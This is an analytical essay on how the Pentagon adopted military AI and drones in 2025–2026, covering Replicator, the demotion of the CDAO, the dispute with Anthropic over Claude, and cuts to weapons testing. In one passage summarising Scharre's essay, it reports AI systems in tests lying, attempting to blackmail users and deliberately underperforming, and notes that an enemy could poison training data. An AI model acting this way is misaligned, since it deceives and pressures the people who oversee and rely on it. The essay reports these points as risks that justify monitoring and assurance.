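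The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that several of the drones chosen for Replicator had repeatedly failed in testing, according to DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025). Kumar would say that this is what testing is for; she told the Brookings audience that the department was "blowing up some boats" and learning a lot. Still, a faster bureaucracy can't field drones that don't work. Scharre's testimony did not claim that institutions explain everything, but the failures count against any version of his argument that does.

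Scharre's prediction about cost is the hardest to check, because the Pentagon has not published what it paid per system. As a crude estimate, if $1 billion had bought 5,000 systems, each would have cost $200,000 on average; if it had bought 2,000, each would have cost $500,000. Both figures are well above the $100,000 he gave for the Orlan-10, but Replicator's money also paid for software and uncrewed boats, so the comparison does not show that anyone added needless requirements.

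The drones that did arrive were useful to some units. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones until Replicator supplied Switchblades and two types of reconnaissance drone. Its commander said they had become some of his most lethal weapons, but his staff spent about an hour listing what needed fixing. Allen thought the Army probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered. By his account, the commander showed the drones to Hegseth in Poland, far from the Taiwan Strait. The Congressional Research Service has asked whether the chosen systems have enough range for the Pacific. The Pentagon's inspector general opened an inquiry in July 2024 that was still running in January 2026.

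### What descends from Replicator

The clearest successor is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new unit within Special Operations Command. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire Replicator portfolio had moved there from DIU. Some insiders objected that Replicator was supposed to show all the services how to buy quickly, and that special forces might keep the programme to themselves, while others pointed to the command's long record of developing new equipment. The work has continued there, and in December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it.

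Counter-drone work is linked to Replicator just as directly, despite the Pentagon's phrase about the entire portfolio. In September 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin made defence against small drones the subject of Replicator 2. Hegseth moved its resources to the new Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in August 2025. When the task force announced its first purchase in January 2026, it still used the Replicator 2 name.

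The link to the much larger drone purchases that followed is weaker. Hegseth issued a memo on "drone dominance" in July 2025, and that November the Army said it wanted at least a million drones within two to three years. Hicks and Sherman are "confident" that Replicator helped lay the foundation, but they identify no office, contract or budget line that carried over from Replicator to the later purchases, and the Army had reason enough to want that many drones because of the war in Ukraine. They also suggest that Replicator may come to be seen as a turning point, citing an April 2026 Wall Street Journal article about a new American drone used in Iran, though according to the article's headline, Iran inspired the drone.

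## 2025–2026: the argument over what slows military AI

In August 2025, the month of Replicator's deadline, the Pentagon moved its AI office, the CDAO, down a level. The office's chief used to report to the deputy secretary and now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. The old reporting line came from a 2021 memo meant to produce an "empowered" chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*.

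In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) called the CDAO's move into the research office a demotion. Plumb had left the CDAO earlier that year, and Michael Horowitz had been a Pentagon official for emerging capabilities. They argued that the forces would take the move as a sign that AI was still an experiment, and that the CDAO's work would go back through the ordinary administrative and budget process. They pointed to a programme for linking data across the military's operations centres. Under its old reporting line, the CDAO had produced a usable first version in 18 months and deployed it worldwide six months later. It is a good example, but Plumb was also defending her own record.

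Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, answered the critics in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* in May 2026. He said the move had made AI "more prominent" and let the office work faster, partly because it no longer had to run its own business office. Michael had also taken over DIU and cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six, including applied AI.

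Neither side gave a before-and-after measure, such as the time from a request to a working tool. Mapes also works for Michael. Mapes's account would be more convincing if Michael controlled the armed services' technology budgets. But GAO found in February that Michael had little guarantee the services' research projects matched his priorities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon's Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026).

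### What the department delivered

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI first" force and gave the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects":

- **GenAI.mil** gives staff across the department access to generative AI.
- **Enterprise Agents** develops AI agents for office work.
- **Agent Network** puts agents into command systems.
- **Swarm Forge** is about people and machines fighting together.
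- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up simulation and testing.
- **Open Arsenal** is meant to turn intelligence into usable capabilities faster.
- **Project Grant** concerns deterrence, though Mapes described it only in abstract terms.

By Mapes's account, GenAI.mil was already running, at first with Google's Gemini model and for unclassified data. Swarm Forge was still inviting proposals. The department had set July as the deadline for first demonstrations across the projects. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reported in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August article in the defence journal War on the Rocks, that the department missed that deadline and said nothing publicly about the projects' status.

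People are using the tools that exist. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Pentagon officials' claim that AI use in the agency had increased by 1,775% in about six months. That is almost 19 times the starting level, which is easy to reach when few people used the tools at first. One use was writing the reports Congress requires, whose number had grown from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Michael said AI had greatly cut the time they took. This reduces bureaucracy, but it is little evidence about AI in combat units.

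The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is better evidence. US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude inside the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that it helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

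Maven shows that the Pentagon can adopt AI deeply in at least one field, although doing so took nine years. But Steckler writes that faster targeting brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. Scharre makes a similar point about airpower in general in his June essay in Foreign Affairs, noting that the United States carried out over 13,000 strikes and Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones.

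### The break with Anthropic

While the Pentagon was preparing to use Claude in Iran, it was in a dispute with Claude's maker, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its account of the dispute from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

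On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision, but a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, with one of the three judges dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

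While the judges were deciding whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Claude, Scharre was interested in whether limits like Anthropic's were the reason the military had been slow to adopt AI.

### Scharre's answer

Scharre's essay *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) came out on 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination. He agreed that the Pentagon had to adopt AI faster and praised the January strategy's focus on speed. He again blamed bureaucracy, slow acquisition and military culture for holding adoption back, and called it a "fallacy" to think that policies or "hand-wringing about ethics" were doing so.

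The essay contains no evidence for this claim, not even an example of a delayed programme. That evidence is in Scharre's earlier book and testimony. Most of the essay is about why a military in a hurry still needs assurance, meaning the testing and evaluation that show a system works as intended. He writes that militaries need rules for AI because they will want their weapons to work, not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical.

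His main example is the Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Humans were "in the loop" both times, but they didn't understand what the system was doing, partly because of the automation. After the second incident the military in effect took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Scharre considers this loss of trust even more damaging than the shootdowns. By his reasoning, a commander who fields an unreliable system may end up unable to use it.

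The Patriot example supports the case for assurance, but it weakens the claim that slow buying makes weapons safe. The Army had owned Patriot since the 1980s, yet after years of conventional acquisition its operators had not learned how the automation could fail.

Scharre adds two cases from cyberspace. Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its designers had built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya worm had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage. Today's language models, he writes, make things up and may feed analysts whatever confirms their existing view of the enemy. An enemy can also poison the models' training data or plant false information where the models will find it. In test settings, AI systems have lied, tried to blackmail users and deliberately underperformed. Scharre calls such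 scheming a new kind of insider threat that would need its own monitoring methods.

An extract from a later essay, posted by Scharre's speakers' agency WWSG, includes the line "If warfighters don't trust the technology, they won't use it." If that is right, testing is part of adoption, not only a delay. Steckler heard of a case that fits this from 2024, when the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi militants. A warship captain put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. But Steckler blames missing doctrine and training, so better testing alone might not have changed the captain's mind.

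### The Pentagon's case

The department's AI office, CDAO, agrees with Scharre about bureaucracy. Its web page *Organization* lists "beating bureaucracy" as half of the office's mission. But Pentagon leaders think limits on use are an obstacle too. GAO summarises the January strategy as requiring models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth has also complained of "stupid" and "overbearing" rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force.

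The serious argument behind this is that the law already restricts what the forces may do, and officials and commanders answer for breaking it. A supplier's terms add a second set of limits, and commanders can't rely on a tool in their plans if its maker may object to a mission. The timing of the dispute shows the danger, because Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic expired the day before the war with Iran began. Until 1 May, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had cleared only one supplier of frontier AI for its most highly classified networks. It then raised the number to eight.

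So the Pentagon can lose access to a model because of its supplier's terms. It is much harder to show that such terms had slowed adoption before the dispute. Central Command was using Claude to pick targets in a major war while Anthropic's two bans were still in place. The Pentagon then chose to remove Claude rather than accept them. It may have been right to refuse the bans on principle, and they could have slowed adoption later, once autonomous weapons worked well enough to use widely. But Scharre was writing about what holds adoption back "today". And if the department depended on one supplier, that was partly a failure of its own purchasing.

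Plumb and Horowitz offer better evidence against Scharre. They write that the Pentagon often delays scaling up AI, "sometimes due to concerns about military use", and that these concerns rest on a misunderstanding of safeguards the department already has. This is close to the hand-wringing Scharre dismisses. However, Plumb and Horowitz give no example of a project that such concerns delayed, and they too call setting speed against responsible use a "false dichotomy".

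The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons doesn't seem to slow military AI much either. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Steckler calls loose by design. The Trump administration has kept the directive but ordered an update by September 2026. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, so he has some stake in its reputation.

### Eight barriers

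Steckler's August 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts the obstacles into eight groups, using autonomous drones as its main case. Scharre's March essay names two of the eight as obstacles, counting acquisition as part of bureaucracy, as Steckler does.

| Steckler's barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Scharre's March essay |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Crewless ships struggle to detect whales and dolphins | Describes AI's failures as a danger, not as a cause of delay |
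| Cultural inertia | The Army kept an ageing drone paired with its Apache helicopters until 2025 | Named |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of Replicator's Switchblade drones | Named |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force retiring an old drone | Omitted |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers cannot use cheap Chinese parts in weapons | Omitted |
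| Testing and evaluation | A Navy helicopter drone flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Wants more of it |
| Integration | Units received Replicator drones without new doctrine for using them | Omitted |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Rejects ethics policy as a main cause |

Scharre's testimony on Replicator had dealt with Chinese parts, Congress and the difficulty of using new technology well, but someone who read only the short March essay would underestimate how much lies outside the Pentagon's control.

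Politics is the clearest example. Jack Shanahan praised Congress's support while he ran the JAIC, but he also told Steckler that he once asked the House subcommittee that funds defence for money and left feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". The members wanted a line-by-line account of what a new organisation would spend on experiments. Such demands are also bureaucracy, but neither the CDAO nor the defence secretary can abolish them.

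Steckler supports Scharre on culture but adds that the Army, after being slow to change, was just as slow to drop a change that didn't work. Steckler's own Army squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to pairing Apaches with drones, while other units were leaving the drones behind on combat deployments. Officers had few ways to report that the idea was failing. Orders to adopt AI faster could make the Army even slower to drop changes that don't work.

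The LUCAS attack drone shows that the barriers can be lowered. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap copy of Iran's Shahed. The military was flying it in combat less than a year later. The drone came through a fast-track programme that the Pentagon had set up in 2022, which supports Scharre's argument that a good purchasing route can make a large difference. It also helped that LUCAS was simple and had a proven design.

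### Whether testing goes with the bureaucracy

In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the CDAO's work on "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. By February 2026 it had filled three of them, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. This suggests that the people in charge of ethics rules have little power, which makes the rules less likely to be a major cause of delay.

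Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives more of GAO's findings. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The CDAO told the auditors it was unlikely to fill the empty posts while restructuring after its move under Michael. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing.

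This supports Scharre's view, because three people and a council that doesn't meet can't be what is slowing a department of three million. It also suggests that assurance suffers from the same weak institutions as adoption. The CDAO's Responsible AI division was supposed to speed up adoption by testing systems rigorously and removing unnecessary rules, so leaving it short-staffed doesn't obviously save any time. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with.

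GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The CDAO counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and GAO warns that the ten it asked about do not represent the rest.

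The cuts to weapons testing were more drastic. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks whether new weapons work before they reach the field. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. He projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would improve the forces' "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". Staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

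Military Times reported that by February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast purchasing routes. The armed services do their own testing, so the other 95 or so may still have been tested, but they lacked a check from outside the service that wanted the weapon. GAO concluded that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if its staff shortages continued.

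In his March essay, Scharre credits Pentagon leaders with a willingness to disrupt the bureaucracy, but he does not mention that they had cut the testing office ten months earlier. The omission is serious because he wants assurance to "catch up", and the cuts removed many of the people who provide it.

Testing does take time, and some of it may not be worth the wait. The Navy spent six years developing and assessing its Fire Scout helicopter drone after the first flight, but accidents grounded the fleet the year after it was cleared, and the Navy later gave up on it. Ukraine has cut approval for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works for a cheap drone flown by a person, but it would be reckless with a system like Patriot. Rushing can also cause delays. Lockheed blamed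 rushed development and poor quality control for years of failed tests on the THAAD missile defence system, which the Army did not field until 16 years after the first contract.

The Pentagon could therefore remove a lot of bureaucracy without cutting the testing Scharre wants. It has abolished its old process for approving requirements and merged scattered purchasing offices, and neither change removed any testing. Steckler worries about even these changes, since companies could at least learn from the old requirements process what the military needed, but the changes are closer to the kind of cuts Scharre has in mind.

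The January strategy goes further by creating a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law, including testing requirements. It also tells the department to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were worth removing, but they argue that operators will learn not to trust a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. Scharre uses Patriot to make much the same point. In June the White House issued a security memorandum that named assurance as one of its four pillars and repeated the 30-day target. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it didn't assign assurance to any office or direct any money to it.
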